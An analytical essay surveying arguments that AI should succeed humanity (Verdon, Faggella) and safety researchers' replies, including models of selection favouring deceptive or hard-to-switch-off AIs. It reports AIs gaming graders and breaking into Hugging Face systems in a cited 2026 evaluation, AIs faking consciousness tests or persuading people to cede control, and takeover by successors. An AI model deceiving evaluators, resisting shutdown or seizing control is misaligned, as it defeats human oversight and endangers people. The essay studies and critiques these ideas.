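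Verdon does not seem to hold this view consistently. A commenter on *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists* reports that he doesn't expect AI to kill everyone, because a world with less consciousness would have less value. That is a decent reason to care about conscious beings, but it does not come from thermodynamics. The founding text also dismisses the fear of highly intelligent machines that feel nothing, because conscious minds would supposedly outcompete them. The physics does not support this, since England's inequality would be the same whether or not the system felt anything.

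### The case for variety

Verdon's argument against regulation relies more on biology. The statistician Ronald Fisher showed that, under certain assumptions, natural selection raises the average fitness of a population at a rate equal to the inherited variation in fitness among its members. Verdon infers that a civilisation adapts faster if it allows more variety in its technologies, companies and laws, and that central control makes it rigid.

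This is sensible advice about most technology. But selection improves a population by removing the members that do badly, and the population survives only because others remain. An investor with shares in a hundred start-ups can afford to lose ninety. Humanity has only one civilisation, so if an experiment destroyed it, there would be no other to learn from the mistake.

Hsu put a version of this to Verdon, saying that worried people would accept as much variety as they could get, so long as it came with the lowest possible risk of disaster for humans. Verdon answered that nobody can make that trade, because cutting off the extremes also cuts off the unpredictable breakthroughs. But societies often make similar trades. Governments restrict work with smallpox, for example, without stopping vaccine research. Separating dangerous work from useful work may be harder in AI, but Fisher's theorem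 does not show that it is impossible.

### The debate with Connor Leahy

In MLStreetTalk's *Showdown Between e/acc Leader And Doomer* (3 February 2024), Verdon defended his views for almost three hours against Connor Leahy, the AI developer who had compared training AI to poking something in a Petri dish. Leahy began by asking whether any technology should be banned. *My thoughts on the Beff Jezos Connor Leahy debate*, written from a position closer to e/acc than to Leahy on policy, called the opening "insufferable" because Verdon avoided a direct answer before agreeing that some technologies possibly should be. This concession is important because, if a ban can be right, the universe's supposed preference for growth does not settle what to do about AI, and people have to look at the dangers of each technology.

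Leahy also asked whether someone whose goal was to maximise free energy should try to trigger the collapse of the false vacuum. Some physicists think empty space may not be in its lowest possible energy state. If so, a bubble of the lower state could one day form and spread at nearly the speed of light, releasing an enormous amount of energy and destroying everything it reached.

Leahy was asking what Verdon's stated goal implied, though some viewers thought the question was in bad faith because Verdon obviously wants no such thing. Verdon later told Hsu that he wants to maximise how long civilisation holds together. That goal avoids the problem, since a universe without a civilisation would not meet it. According to Zvi's *On the Debate Between Jezos and Leahy*, Verdon also briefly admitted that free energy and growth were not the only things he valued for their own sake.

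However, anyone who wants civilisation to last has a strong reason to be careful. Suppose rapid development carries a 1% chance of destroying civilisation each year, and slower development a 0.1% chance. If those risks never changed, civilisation would last a hundred years on average in the first case and a thousand in the second. Verdon would say that going slowly is the greater risk, and he gives the example of an asteroid wiping out a stagnant Earth. But the last asteroid known to have caused a mass extinction struck 66 million years ago, so taking a few extra decades to develop AI would add almost nothing to the risk from asteroids.

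His argument about tyranny is better. He thinks that a government powerful enough to stop AI everywhere would keep the best AI for itself and use it to manipulate everyone else, so he wants many people to own powerful AI. He has called for a "Second Amendment" for computing power, after the American right to bear arms. Spreading AI widely could stop one company or state from dominating the others, but it would not keep humans in charge if all the AIs became much more capable than their owners.

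Zvi complained that Verdon kept making a reasonable claim and then switching to a much stronger one. He found Verdon far more reasonable in the debate than on Twitter. Verdon partly agrees. He told Hsu's colleague that he had created Beff Jezos as an "instrumental character", because Twitter rewarded extreme opinions and he wanted to pull discussion away from AI safety. So it is hard to know how literally to take posts like the one quoted in Reason's *Guillaume Verdon* (2024), where he says e/acc is building "the conduit for the thermodynamic god that created us". The founding text is better evidence of what he believes, because he wrote it as philosophy and makes much the same argument at length under his own name.

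### Human survival and the movement in 2026

By 2026 Verdon sounded friendlier to humans. He told Hsu that climbing the Kardashev scale "doesn't mean we have to leave our brains behind", and that he wanted people and machines to live in symbiosis. He pointed out that the brain runs on about 20 watts, far less than the best AI models need. He also thought AI could help people redesign their genes and become healthier and more intelligent, and he advised anyone who loves the biological substrate to accelerate that too.

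But he was much less hopeful for people who want to stay as they are. He expects them to "progressively become low fitness and die out", and often sums up the choice as "accelerate or die". He also expects some machines to have no ties to humans at all. He said he was "at peace with all these paths happening", because he thinks anything that can happen will. He accepts a future in which unmodified humans disappear because they could not keep up, though he is not calling for anyone's death and would upload his own mind if he could. That acceptance makes him a successionist, but a milder one than the founding text suggests.

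Verdon used to want no central control by government, but now thinks some balance is important and that AI may eventually need some regulation, though none of the current proposals seem right to him. He rejects an agreement between the United States and China to pause AI because he is sure both would cheat. He also tells people who worry about an AI catastrophe that they make it more likely by thinking about it. That could be true of a laboratory that builds a dangerous model to study the danger, but thinking about a disaster can also help prevent it, as when engineers make bridges safer by studying how they might collapse.

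He told Manifold that "we won", at least for now, because the movement had helped hold off regulation and the Trump administration's AI policy had mostly been good. He added that the trend might be reversing. Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz had backed Donald Trump in July 2024, partly because they disliked the Biden administration's AI policy. Masnick argued on the technology blog Techdirt in June 2026 that Trump was now shutting AI down, and that the two investors had really wanted access and power.

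## Daniel Faggella's "worthy successor"

Daniel Faggella, who runs the AI market research company Emerj, thinks machines should eventually take over from us, provided that they are good enough. He calls such a machine a "worthy successor", the phrase Moravec used in 1993, and thinks the race between today's AI companies will probably produce an unworthy one. He is much choosier than Verdon, who says he is at peace with whatever minds come out of the competition for energy.

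Faggella has promoted the idea in essays, at conferences and on a podcast, The Trajectory. Koetsier, in *After AGI with Dan Faggella*, describes hearing him speak at a conference in Panama and credits him with interviewing nearly 1,000 AI leaders. The podcast's page *Joscha Bach* says the show asks leading researchers and policymakers "what's after man" and how to create a worthy successor. Bach, a cognitive scientist, was the sixth guest in a series on the subject. The biologist Michael Levin and Emmett Shear, who was briefly OpenAI's chief executive, have also appeared.

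### What makes a successor worthy

Faggella's essay "A Worthy Successor" defines a worthy successor as a posthuman intelligence so capable and morally valuable that you would gladly prefer that it, rather than humanity, determine the future path of life. This describes a control succession.

The definition nearly guarantees approval, because anyone who would gladly prefer an AI to humanity has stopped objecting to it. A firm opponent of succession could accept the definition but believe that no machine will ever meet it. Faggella's substantive claims are that such a machine is possible and that building one should be the moral aim of research on artificial general intelligence (AI that can do whatever people can do, or AGI).

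Faggella requires that a successor be conscious and that its powers keep growing. He sometimes calls the second requirement "autopoiesis", a word biologists coined for the way a living cell keeps producing its own parts. More often he writes about "potentia", a term he takes from the seventeenth-century philosopher Baruch Spinoza. Spinoza held that everything strives to continue existing and has some power to do so. By potentia, Faggella means all the powers that help a living thing persist, from a shell or a sense of smell to language and mathematics.

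New powers also give a creature new things to care about. A flatworm can find food and avoid light, but it can't enjoy a joke or worry about its grandchildren. Faggella infers that most of what is valuable is undiscovered, and that minds with far more potentia than ours could discover it.

Each requirement rules out a future that the other would allow. Requiring consciousness excludes machines that spread through the galaxy and learn everything there is to know, with nobody there to enjoy it. Conscious machines could still spend a billion years repeating the same pleasant experience, so Faggella also requires that they keep developing. The first requirement makes him more careful than Land, who never asked whether his machines would feel anything.

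But a being in constant agony could meet both requirements if it kept getting more capable, and so could a happy one that killed every human for their land. Shiller at least specified that his artificial beings would live well. Faggella can answer that nobody would gladly prefer a tormented or murderous successor, so neither would be worthy. This is true, but it means that the two requirements are only part of what makes a successor worthy, and the rest depends on what people happen to be glad about.

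### Humans and simpler animals

Faggella argues mainly by comparing us with much simpler animals. If, half a billion years ago, flatworms had been able to stop life from developing beyond the flatworm, there would have been no music, friendship or science, and we can see that this would have been a terrible loss. But humans, he argues, are probably nowhere near the limit of what a mind can be. If we insist that no greater mind should ever be in charge, we may cause an equally large loss, and we are no better able to imagine it than the flatworms were.

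The claim about limits is hard to dispute. David Shapiro, a writer on AI, no longer believes that humans are only a stepping stone, but he still finds this part of the case compelling. In *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, Shapiro (2026) argues that unless humans have souls or magic, there is no scientific or engineering reason why we must stay superior to machines.

The comparison also improves on de Garis and Sutton's version of the next-stage argument, which relied mostly on the order in which things had appeared. Faggella thinks humans are better than flatworms because we can do and experience more, which is a standard separate from order. As he acknowledges, a later stage could be worse by that standard.

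However, flatworms still live in ponds and oceans all over the world, and the animals that became our ancestors did not need them to step aside. The comparison supports letting greater minds come into existence. It takes another argument to show that those minds should govern, and a further one to show that they should have the planet to themselves.

Also, unlike flatworms, billions of people have plans for their children and opinions about the future, so replacing them would mean overruling them. And when we approve of evolution in hindsight, we are judging a process that produced us. A successor would probably approve of its own arrival in the same way, even if a neutral observer would have thought it a disaster.

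The way humans treat simpler animals is not very reassuring either. If our successors are as far above us as Faggella hopes, we would have to rely on them to treat us better than we have treated most of those animals, and neither of his two requirements ensures that they would.

### Why he thinks human rule must end

Faggella calls the hope of keeping humans in charge forever an "Eternal Hominid Kingdom" and thinks it is a fantasy. Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully* quotes him making a similar point about value, that he doesn't think humans could be the "eternal locus" of everything that matters morally.

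He is surely right about eternity, but that, like Sutton's forecast, is no reason for people to give up control in their own lifetimes or their children's.

Faggella's view that permanent rule would also be undesirable depends on the comparison with animals, and it gives him an unusually strong reason to be patient. The Earth may stay habitable for about another billion years. If a successor's value depends on how long it flourishes, waiting a century would lose about one ten-millionth of that value. The wait would be worthwhile if it raised the chance of a good successor by even that proportion.

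The calculation changes if waiting is dangerous. If something other than AI, such as a nuclear war or an engineered disease, has a 0.1% chance each year of permanently ending civilisation, a century of waiting carries nearly a 10% chance of leaving no successor at all. If the chance of a good successor is 50% today, a century of work would have to raise it to just over 55% to make up for that risk. That is a much harder target, but hardly impossible given how little anyone knows about consciousness now.

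Barnett objects to delay because everyone alive today will die of old age in the meantime. This concern for living people gives Faggella little reason to hurry, because he thinks the long future of life matters so much more than what happens to one generation.

### What he wants done now

Faggella's views on the present are closer to those of people who fear AI than to Verdon's. He expects an unworthy successor by default, because companies and countries racing each other will build whatever is most powerful and have no competitive reason to make it conscious or good. He wants international coordination to prevent this, and a serious public discussion of what kind of minds should succeed humans. "This is an advocacy group for the slowing down of AI progress, if anything," he told *Wired* in June 2025, and he denied advocating the destruction of humanity.

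Faggella has said less about how this would work. In the interview for TechTarget's *A vision of an AI future that might not include humans*, he said there should be the right amount of AI regulation, a position too general to dispute. An agreement to slow the race would need someone to inspect data centres and punish cheats. Sutton and Verdon both reject authorities with that kind of power. Faggella accepts the need for governance, but he would be asking governments to keep control only until they find something better to hand it to, and governments don't usually give up power on those terms.

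Somebody who wants AI to remain a tool forever could sign the same treaty as Faggella, and they would disagree only about what should end it. Faggella thinks research during the pause should find out what consciousness is and how to tell whether a machine has it. Work on keeping AI obedient could give researchers more time to do this, but he would not regard an obedient AI as the goal, however safe it was.

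His public message may also work against the policy. Once people accept that a good enough AI ought to take over, they will argue about whether a particular AI is good enough, and the companies selling AIs will have a financial interest in saying that theirs are. A laboratory could borrow the phrase "worthy successor" and leave out the part about slowing down. Faggella can't be blamed for every misuse of his slogan, but such a company would find it easier to adopt than "do not build this yet".

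### The gatherings in San Francisco and New York

In June 2025 Faggella held a symposium called "Worthy Successor" in San Francisco. Today's General Counsel's *AI Experts Gather to Brainstorm Humanity’s Future* (2025) summarises *Wired*'s report of about 100 guests in a $30 million mansion overlooking the Golden Gate Bridge. Kylie Robison, the *Wired* reporter who was there, wrote that Faggella had told her in advance that the event was about a posthuman transition, not AGI that remains a tool for ever. Faggella said on LinkedIn that the guests included researchers from all the top Western AI laboratories. Their attendance doesn't show that they agreed with him, and he had good reason to make the guest list sound impressive.

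One of the three talks was by the writer Ginevra Davis, who argued that human values might be impossible to translate into a machine, so trying to fix our preferences in one could be short-sighted. She proposed "cosmic alignment", which means building AI that looks for more universal values than the ones we have found so far. It would be hard to know when the AI had found them. If it told us that something we thought monstrous was a universal value, we would have only our own values to judge whether it was right.

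The philosopher Michael Edward Johnson spoke second. He said that if value lies in consciousness, building AI without understanding consciousness is dangerous, since we might enslave something that can suffer or trust something that can't. He wanted to teach both humans and machines to pursue "the good", which he hoped science could one day define. Faggella spoke last, setting out his two requirements and warning that the race to AGI was reckless.

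Robison noticed that the speakers assumed superintelligence was coming soon. They spent no time on the critics who doubt that machines like today's could be conscious at all, although Faggella thinks a successor's worth depends on whether it is conscious.

Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, openly dissented at the second symposium, held at the New York Academy of Sciences in September 2025. According to Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity*, he told the invited audience that he wanted AI to be a tool that helps humans flourish, and that this was still an option. Faggella called him brave for coming and told him he was in "probably the only room in the country" where most people disagreed with him.

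That was Faggella's impression, not a count, but his cheerfulness about it is odd. If he is right that nearly everyone outside the room sides with Carson, nearly everyone would have to change their minds before humanity could gladly prefer a successor. Carson's position also has a weakness, which Johnson had pointed out in San Francisco. An AI that can suffer would not be just a tool, whatever its owners called it. Carson needs either a way to build very capable machines that feel nothing or a way to tell when a machine does feel something.

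### Checking for consciousness

Faggella needs such a test even more than Carson does, because if humanity hands the future to a machine that feels nothing and then dies out, nobody will be left to discover the mistake. If Carson wrongly decides that a machine feels nothing, he may treat it terribly, but people could discover the mistake later and stop.

Scientists do not agree on what makes a brain conscious, so they can't look for the same thing in a computer. Asking the machine doesn't help much, because language models learn from an enormous amount of writing by conscious people. A model could describe the taste of coffee or the fear of death very well whether or not it had any inner life. Training can also make a model claim to be conscious or deny it. And if an AI had to pass a test for consciousness before it could run the world, an AI that wanted that power would have a strong reason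 to learn how to pass.

Even a fairly good test for consciousness would leave too much doubt to stake the future of life on its results. If 20 of 100 candidate AIs were conscious, the test might pass 19 of them, but also 8 of the 80 that feel nothing. Then 8 of the 27 AIs that passed, or about 30%, would not be conscious.

In practice we wouldn't even know the odds. Doctors measure how often a blood test is wrong by trying it on patients whose illness they can confirm another way, but we have no other way to confirm whether a machine is conscious. We can check a test on awake and anaesthetised humans, and perhaps on some animals, but a computer may differ from all of them in the respect that matters.

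We can't strictly prove that other people are conscious, but they share our kind of brain and evolutionary history, which is good evidence that they feel roughly what we feel. We have much less evidence about a designed mind, so the lack of proof about other people is a weak defense of Faggella. A better defense is that the science may improve, which is another reason for the delay he wants. But there may never be a good enough test, in which case, by his own standard, we should never hand over to a successor.

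### Whether anyone can measure potentia

Shapiro's best guess is that potentia means "the spark of life", and he thinks Faggella offers the mystical version of the argument. That isn't quite fair, since a list of powers is fairly concrete. But it is a bad sign that an interested reader can't tell what the theory's central term means.

A critic writing on LessWrong in 2026 argues that people in technology keep choosing a scientific-sounding quantity as the source of all value, and that every such quantity gives absurd results when maximized. Complexity is a popular choice. In mathematics, the Kolmogorov complexity of a string of digits is the length of the shortest computer program that prints it. A short program can print a million digits of pi, so their complexity is low. A million random digits have no pattern to exploit, so the program has to contain nearly the whole list, which means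 random noise scores highest on this measure.

Entropy does no better, because an evenly spread cloud of gas has more of it than any living thing made from the same atoms. Some people then switch to negentropy, which measures how far a system is from that disordered state, and the critic replies that a universe frozen at absolute zero would have the most. "Intelligence" seems to escape this objection only because nobody has defined it precisely enough to work out what absurd state would maximize it. The critic suspects that Faggella gave an old word a new use to escape the objection in the same way.

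The simplest form of this objection fails because random noise and thin gas can't do anything to keep themselves going, so they have almost no potentia. Potentia is also broader than intelligence, because it includes senses, bodies and ways of moving. Faggella therefore means something different from the quantities on the critic's list.

It is hard to say which of two beings has more potentia. One clearly has more if it can do everything the other can do and something else besides, but this is rare. A bat can find a moth in the dark by listening for echoes, a human can do algebra, and some flatworms can regrow a whole body from a small piece. To rank these animals, we have to decide how much each power is worth. Potentia was supposed to settle that sort of question, but it includes no way to weigh one power against another. An AI might do a million things that we can't and still be unable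 to grieve for a friend, and whether it outranks us then depends on how much the ability to grieve is worth.

Faggella also defines potentia by what helps a living thing persist, and maximizing that could be bad in its own way. The best survivor might be a swarm of indestructible machines that thought only about defence. If they were conscious and kept inventing better armour, they would meet both of his requirements. He would presumably hate this outcome, which suggests that he values music and science for themselves, not because they help us survive.

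His essay "Muses, not Sirens" applies this outlook to men who take AIs as romantic partners. A muse, in his sense, is an AI girlfriend who gets a man to concentrate and work harder by drawing on his wish to earn a woman's love. The LessWrong critic objects that this leaves out love for the other person. The essay is partly defensible as advice, since a man with an AI girlfriend is probably better off if she encourages him than if she keeps him idle. But most people who love someone would be insulted to be told that the purpose of their love was to make them more productive.

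### The reply that it is about processes

One reader answered the critic by defending a different version of the project, in which potentia is closer to what researchers call open-endedness than to a quantity to maximise. Evolution and cultures are open-ended in this sense because they keep producing new things without aiming at a final result. In this version, potentia also ought to respect the individuality of the people involved. The reader thinks Faggella is asking which processes should govern the future, for instance how democratic or decentralised they should be, and is not presuming that AIs will replace humans. The reader also worries about never asking this question, because if humans stayed in control for ever, they might cause AIs enormous suffering or get stuck under a totalitarian government.

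This is a more attractive project than the one in Faggella's essay, and it avoids the bad maximum because it doesn't set a target. His definition doesn't require anyone to die, but it does require an intelligence that we would prefer to humanity as the guide of life's future, and he told Robison that his symposium was not about AI that remains a tool. The reader would be satisfied with a process in which humans and AIs share power indefinitely, with neither dominant, but it isn't clear that Faggella would be, since he thinks that keeping human-like minds in charge would hold everything else back.

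### Whose gladness counts

Faggella's definition depends on what "you" would gladly prefer, and different people would give different answers. The same AI is unlikely to satisfy a devout Christian who believes that God gave humans their place in the world, a farmer who wants her land to stay in the family, and a physicist who cares mainly that somebody eventually finds out how the universe works.

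If everyone has to agree, one person can block succession indefinitely, preserving the hominid kingdom Faggella dislikes. If a majority is enough, billions of people could permanently lose their say in the future because slightly more people voted the other way. Democracies normally limit that harm by holding another election, but after a real handover, humans who changed their minds could not reverse it. If the people who build the AI decide, the choice belongs to a few hundred employees, whose views are probably closer to those of Faggella's guests than to those of the public.

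A very capable AI could also produce this gladness by being charming and patient and knowing exactly what to say to each person. After talking to it every day for ten years, most people might sincerely want it in charge, but this would show that it was persuasive, which an unworthy successor could be too. For the preference to count for much, it would have to come from people who had examined the AI without being under its influence, and who had some way of understanding a mind that, by Faggella's own account, is as far above them as they are above a flatworm.

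## Safety researchers on whether an AI successor would be worth having

Faggella expects the race between AI companies to produce an unworthy successor. Many AI safety researchers expect the same, and a few have thought hard about what a worthy one would be like. They grant the successionists two premises, that AIs could matter morally and that humans need not rule forever. But they dispute that a successor would be worth having if companies kept building the most capable AI they could and nobody took much care over its goals. Verdon accepts whatever comes of that, and Sutton thinks we should be proud of it. In the late 1990s, Eliezer Yudkowsky welcomed superintelligence whether or not humans survived it, because he expected such an intelligent mind to work out what was right. He later reversed his view.

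### Which AIs would be good successors

Paul Christiano, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, took up the question in a 2018 post, "When is unaligned AI morally valuable?" An unaligned AI, one that does not try to do what its operators want, might still have goals worth pursuing.

Christiano considers an AI a good successor if he would rather give it control of the world than accept a gamble with a 90% chance of an aligned AI and a 10% chance of extinction. If an aligned AI is worth 100 points and extinction is worth zero, a good successor must be worth more than 90. He guessed that unaligned AI would, on average, recover only about a quarter of the value we would lose by failing at alignment, though he thought further work might lower that figure to zero or raise it above 90%. An average of a quarter could mean that all unaligned AIs are mediocre, or that one in four is wonderful and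 the rest are worthless, in which case it would be extremely useful to know how to tell them apart.

Christiano did not think sympathy would tell us whether an AI successor was worth having. In a passage quoted in Barnett's *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, he describes a common feeling that we should be happy for our AI descendants whatever they choose to do. People who feel this way agree that a paperclip maker would be a bad heir, but they don't expect anyone to build something with such dull goals. Christiano thinks they are picturing children, and that it would be just as accurate to picture corporations. An automated PepsiCo might spread through the galaxy doing some strange equivalent of maximising profit. This is awkward for Moravec and Sutton, because a corporation also comes out of human culture and can outlive its founders, but hardly anyone would leave it the galaxy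 for that reason.

Christiano also distinguished two questions that are easy to confuse, whether an AI can suffer and whether it has goals that we should be glad to see it achieve. A cruel man can suffer, so we shouldn't torture him, but that is no reason to put him in charge. Christiano worried that compassionate people would start by arguing for treating AIs well and end up arguing that AIs should get whatever they want. He thought companies would soon be able to train an AI to seem sympathetic, and that anyone who doubted it would then look like a monster. He also acknowledged the opposite danger, that people can be terrible to creatures that deserve better.

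For Barnett, the two properties are more closely related, because he counts any conscious being's satisfactions. Christiano had cautioned against relying on this in the discussion under his post. He argued that an AI whose goal only happens to involve good experiences isn't trying to produce them, so there will probably be few. An AI that makes paperclips would keep its workers happy only if happy workers made more paperclips. Another commenter pointed out that a worthless AI could be worse than a nuclear war that killed everyone, since it might spread across space that other intelligent life would otherwise have used.

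To show that at least some unaligned AIs would be good successors, Christiano described a plan that he called insane. We simulate a planet like ours until evolution produces a civilisation slightly less advanced than our own, then show its people the real world and hand it over to them. They came about much as we did, so it is hard to explain why their future should count for less than ours. If every civilisation did this, each would give up its own world and receive another's, and all would avoid the 10% risk of extinction. A selfish civilisation could accept a new world without giving up its old one, so we would first test whether the simulated people were willing to make the same trade.

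One reader objected that predicting what simulated aliens would do with real power might be as hard as alignment. Companies are also unlikely to build anything close to this example. It makes the successor acceptable by giving it a history like ours, whereas a language model starts from human writing and then learns whatever its developers reward.

Christiano would not hand over the world even to an AI that he thought was probably good. Like the commenter who answered Barnett, he wanted to keep our options open, so an unaligned successor was only his plan B. Faggella's view is nearly the reverse, since he sees the successor as the goal. Christiano still thought the research was urgent, because most questions in moral philosophy can wait until we have aligned AI to help with them, while the question of which successors would be good matters most if we never get aligned AI.

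### What competition would select for

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, asks which AIs would spread, regardless of what we thought of them. Natural selection can occur without genes if individuals vary, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some kinds spread faster than others. Hendrycks expects AIs to meet all three conditions. Armies and companies will want different systems for different jobs. Developers will base new models on old ones, or at least reuse the data and designs that worked. Customers will adopt some models and abandon others, as they abandoned Internet Explorer for Chrome.

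He argues that this process favours selfishness, by which he means behaviour that spreads an individual's own kind at the expense of others, with or without bad intentions. Male lions often kill cubs that other males have fathered, which makes the mothers ready to mate sooner, so a gene that made a lion kind to every cub would soon be outnumbered.

If one company tells its AI never to break the law and a rival tells its AI not to get caught breaking it, the rival's AI can also profit from breaking the law undetected. It will tend to earn more, and other companies will copy it. An AI that is hard to switch off will also outlast one that is easy to switch off. One careful developer can't prevent this, because its AIs have to compete with everyone else's.

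Hendrycks thinks competition has been eroding safety for decades. IBM's chess program Deep Blue followed rules that people could read, while AlphaZero taught itself, and its choice of moves was much harder to explain. Language models then developed abilities that their makers had neither planned nor noticed before release. These examples are good evidence that developers will trade understanding for performance. They are weaker evidence about selfishness, since AlphaZero was no more selfish than Deep Blue.

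He accuses thinkers such as Page, Schmidhuber and Sutton of confusing evolution with progress. Evolution gave us a taste for sugar that makes us ill and a readiness to hate strangers. Unrestrained evolution would also be bad for our supposed heirs. Animals have spent hundreds of millions of years evolving claws against shells and toxins against antibodies, often without ending up better off than their ancestors. AIs in the same position might fight one another forever, and would suffer if they were capable of it.

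But a selfish successor need not be worthless. Natural selection made humans too, and most of us think human lives are worth having. The argument gives us good reason to fear how such AIs would treat us, but much less reason to think their own lives would be bad. It does weaken the case for trusting competition to pick a good successor, as Verdon does, because a trait can spread without being good for anybody.

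### Cowen's demand for a model

In an April 2023 blog post, *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, the economist Tyler Cowen complained that Hendrycks had put the probability of doom above 80% on the strength of verbal arguments. Biology and economics have many formal models of selection, and Cowen wanted to see one that included two simple assumptions. The first was that people will copy and recommend the AIs that please them, at least at first, and that few people seek ruthless assistants. The second was that people can make an AI's resources depend on its results, as employers do with staff, and stop investing in one that shirks.

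Some philosophers have since developed the first point. Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, argue that evolution can be more or less Darwinian, and that the argument that AI will be selfish gets weaker the more somebody directs the process. Boudry, in *Will humanity be subjugated by superintelligent AIs*, compares AIs to dogs, which people bred to be friendly and obedient. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) similarly argues that developers select AIs for satisfying users, which should make them servile flatterers with no wish to dominate anyone.

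Breeders can usually find out whether a dog bites, but someone choosing an AI sees only how it behaves while they are watching. Hendrycks had already listed appearing useful among the traits likely to spread. This leaves open what a model will do when pleasing people and benefiting them require different actions.

In *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, Harris (2026) models AIs that design their own successors while humans decide how much computing power each one gets. Biological mutations are small and random, but an AI could design something completely unlike itself, so success need not increase over time. Success does increase to the highest level the AIs can reach if it has an upper limit and every AI has some minimum chance of leaving a line of descendants just like itself. Under these conditions, if deceiving the human judges adds to an AI's success on top of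 real ability, selection produces AIs that are both able and deceptive.

Even a small advantage could let deceptive AIs take over a population. If 1% of AIs deceive their judges, and this gives them 20% more copies per generation than equally able honest ones, they will make up about 6% of the population after ten generations and about 99% after fifty. Harris suggests allocating computing power by objective tests instead of human judgement. That would help with tasks such as writing code that runs, but nobody has an objective test of whether a mind would be a good successor.

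In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao (2026) describe a model in which humans have more bargaining power. Some copies of an AI spend resources on helping people, while others use everything to multiply. Helping leaves fewer resources for multiplying, and if it only makes humanity richer, unhelpful AIs benefit too. But copies of the same AI may all fail at once, because they share software and data centres, and people can then choose which ones to restore.

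A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this could favour helpfulness. In a normal year, each unhelpful copy becomes 2 copies, and each helpful copy becomes 1.5. In one year out of ten, a fault disables them all, and people restore only the helpful ones. An AI design that produces no helpful copies grows fastest until the first fault and then dies out. The design that does best in the long run makes 40% of its copies helpful and grows by about 55% a year, compared with 44% for a design whose copies are all helpful. But if half of the unhelpful copies could recover by themselves, the best share of helpful copies would drop to zero.

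In the full model too, AIs stop helping once they can restore themselves well enough, or if people are too bad at telling helpful copies from the rest. Checking also takes effort, and everybody benefits when someone else does it, so people may stop. Even if AIs remain somewhat helpful, they may not help enough for humans to survive. Harsh punishment can backfire by making it more rewarding to evade the checks than to behave well. Lo and Zhao cite a 2026 evaluation at OpenAI in which much of the activity of roughly 1,200 agents went into understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them. About 700 of them took part in breaking into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

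Cowen was right that the result depends on what people reward, and the models don't support anything as definite as an 80% chance of doom. But he limited both of his assumptions to the early days of AI. Succession concerns the later period when AIs no longer need us, and in Lo and Zhao's model the incentive to help people disappears at that point.

### What a successor might lack

In his essay *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024), Scott Alexander describes one future he could accept and one he could not. In the first, AIs have hopes that we would recognise. They live alongside humans for a while and then settle the galaxy, where they argue about politics, make art too strange for us to follow and remember us fondly. Humans stay on Earth or gradually die out. In the second, a paperclip-making AI with no inner life kills everyone and recycles the historical records. Alexander expects something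 in between, and whether he could accept it would depend on the details.

He cares most about whether an AI successor would be conscious. Anything clever enough to replace us might be, or consciousness might arise from only a few ways of processing information. He notes that human consciousness seems to be associated with brain waves, and that current AIs have nothing like them. This is weak evidence that current AIs aren't conscious, because nobody knows whether consciousness depends on brain waves.

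He would also like there to be many distinct AIs, and doubts that millions of copies of one model would be more like a nation than a hive mind. He worries, too, that AIs might not care about art. Any ambitious machine will study physics because it is useful, but people may make art largely to impress one another, and our love of music may be an accident of how the brain is built. An AI optimised for a single goal might have neither the desire to impress nor the love of music.

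One reader asked why we should value a happy civilisation less because its joy didn't come from art. The objection seems right if art is only a source of pleasure. Individuality is harder to dismiss, since friendship and love need at least two people, but neither art nor individuality matters as much as consciousness.

The point about art also fills a gap in Hendrycks's argument. If competition is fierce enough, anything that uses resources without helping an AI to win is a handicap, and that could include most of what makes a life worth living. This might not happen, since natural selection was fierce too and humans still developed music. But evolution could change bodies and brains only slightly at a time, while a designer can leave things out.

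Alexander has little hope that we will avoid the problem by merging with AIs. For about ten years after Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, a grandmaster working with a chess program could beat a program playing alone. Now the human adds nothing, and Alexander expects any advantage for cyborgs to be just as brief.

Alexander has one objection even to a conscious, artistic successor, which is that it might kill us to take our place. He imagines that an alien fleet is coming to kill us and take the Earth, and that we find a way to stop it. He thinks even Page would want to use it, although the aliens are more advanced than we are and have hopes of their own. He adds that aliens who would kill us for our planet are not as superior as they think. The example resembles Bernard Williams's story, but Williams relied on loyalty to our own kind, while Alexander appeals to rights to life, liberty and property.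 Since anybody can claim those rights, his argument avoids the comparison with racism that troubled Williams. But it gives him less reason to object to successors who replace us peacefully, and he says he would be most willing to accept those.

He concludes that an AI he would trust with the future "won't appear by default". Making a successor we could be proud of would take the same kind of work as making an AI we could trust to decide whether it should succeed us.

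### Between domination and surrender

In 2024 Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, published the essay series "Otherness and control in the age of AGI". He worries that people and AIs might harm each other, and in the essays he looks for a way to avoid both harms.

The first essay discusses Timothy Treadwell, an activist who spent thirteen summers among grizzly bears in Alaska. He petted and talked to them, and refused to carry bear spray. In 2003 a bear killed and ate him and his girlfriend. Carlsmith thinks Treadwell was right to see the bears as fellow creatures but also needed to remember that they were bears. It will be harder to remember what AIs are, because companies will have trained them to seem human. Carlsmith also dislikes talk of paperclip makers, because it encourages us to imagine a factory killing us. An AI that kills people might feel nothing,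 or it might be like an enemy soldier with fears and an anxious mother, whom we may still have to fight.

In a lecture at Stanford that October, Carlsmith explained how thinking about AI risk can turn into a desire for total control. It starts from what he calls "deep atheism", a distrust of both nature and intelligence. On this view, no good being made the universe, and intelligence alone won't lead agents to share our values, which is roughly the orthogonality thesis. Competition can't be relied on either, because it favors anyone willing to sacrifice goodness for power. So it seems the future will be good only if agents with your values control it.

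Carlsmith finds much of this plausible, but points out that it applies to humans too. If small differences in values become enormous once somebody can rearrange every atom, your best friend's ideal universe might seem as worthless to you as one full of paperclips. You would then have the same reason to stop your friend from gaining power as to stop an AI. People who follow this reasoning to its conclusion want to be dictator of the universe themselves, like the AI they fear.

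Carlsmith argues that what a paperclip-making AI does is wrong whatever its goal. It kills people, steals from them and overthrows their governments, which would still be wrong if it did so to fill the universe with happy humans. He points out that people already have rules for living with others whose values differ from theirs. They may not reorganise a neighbour's garden because they find his hobby there pointless, but they may stop him from torturing someone in it. Carlsmith wants our dealings with AIs to follow the same mixture of tolerance, property rights and some direct concern for what others want.

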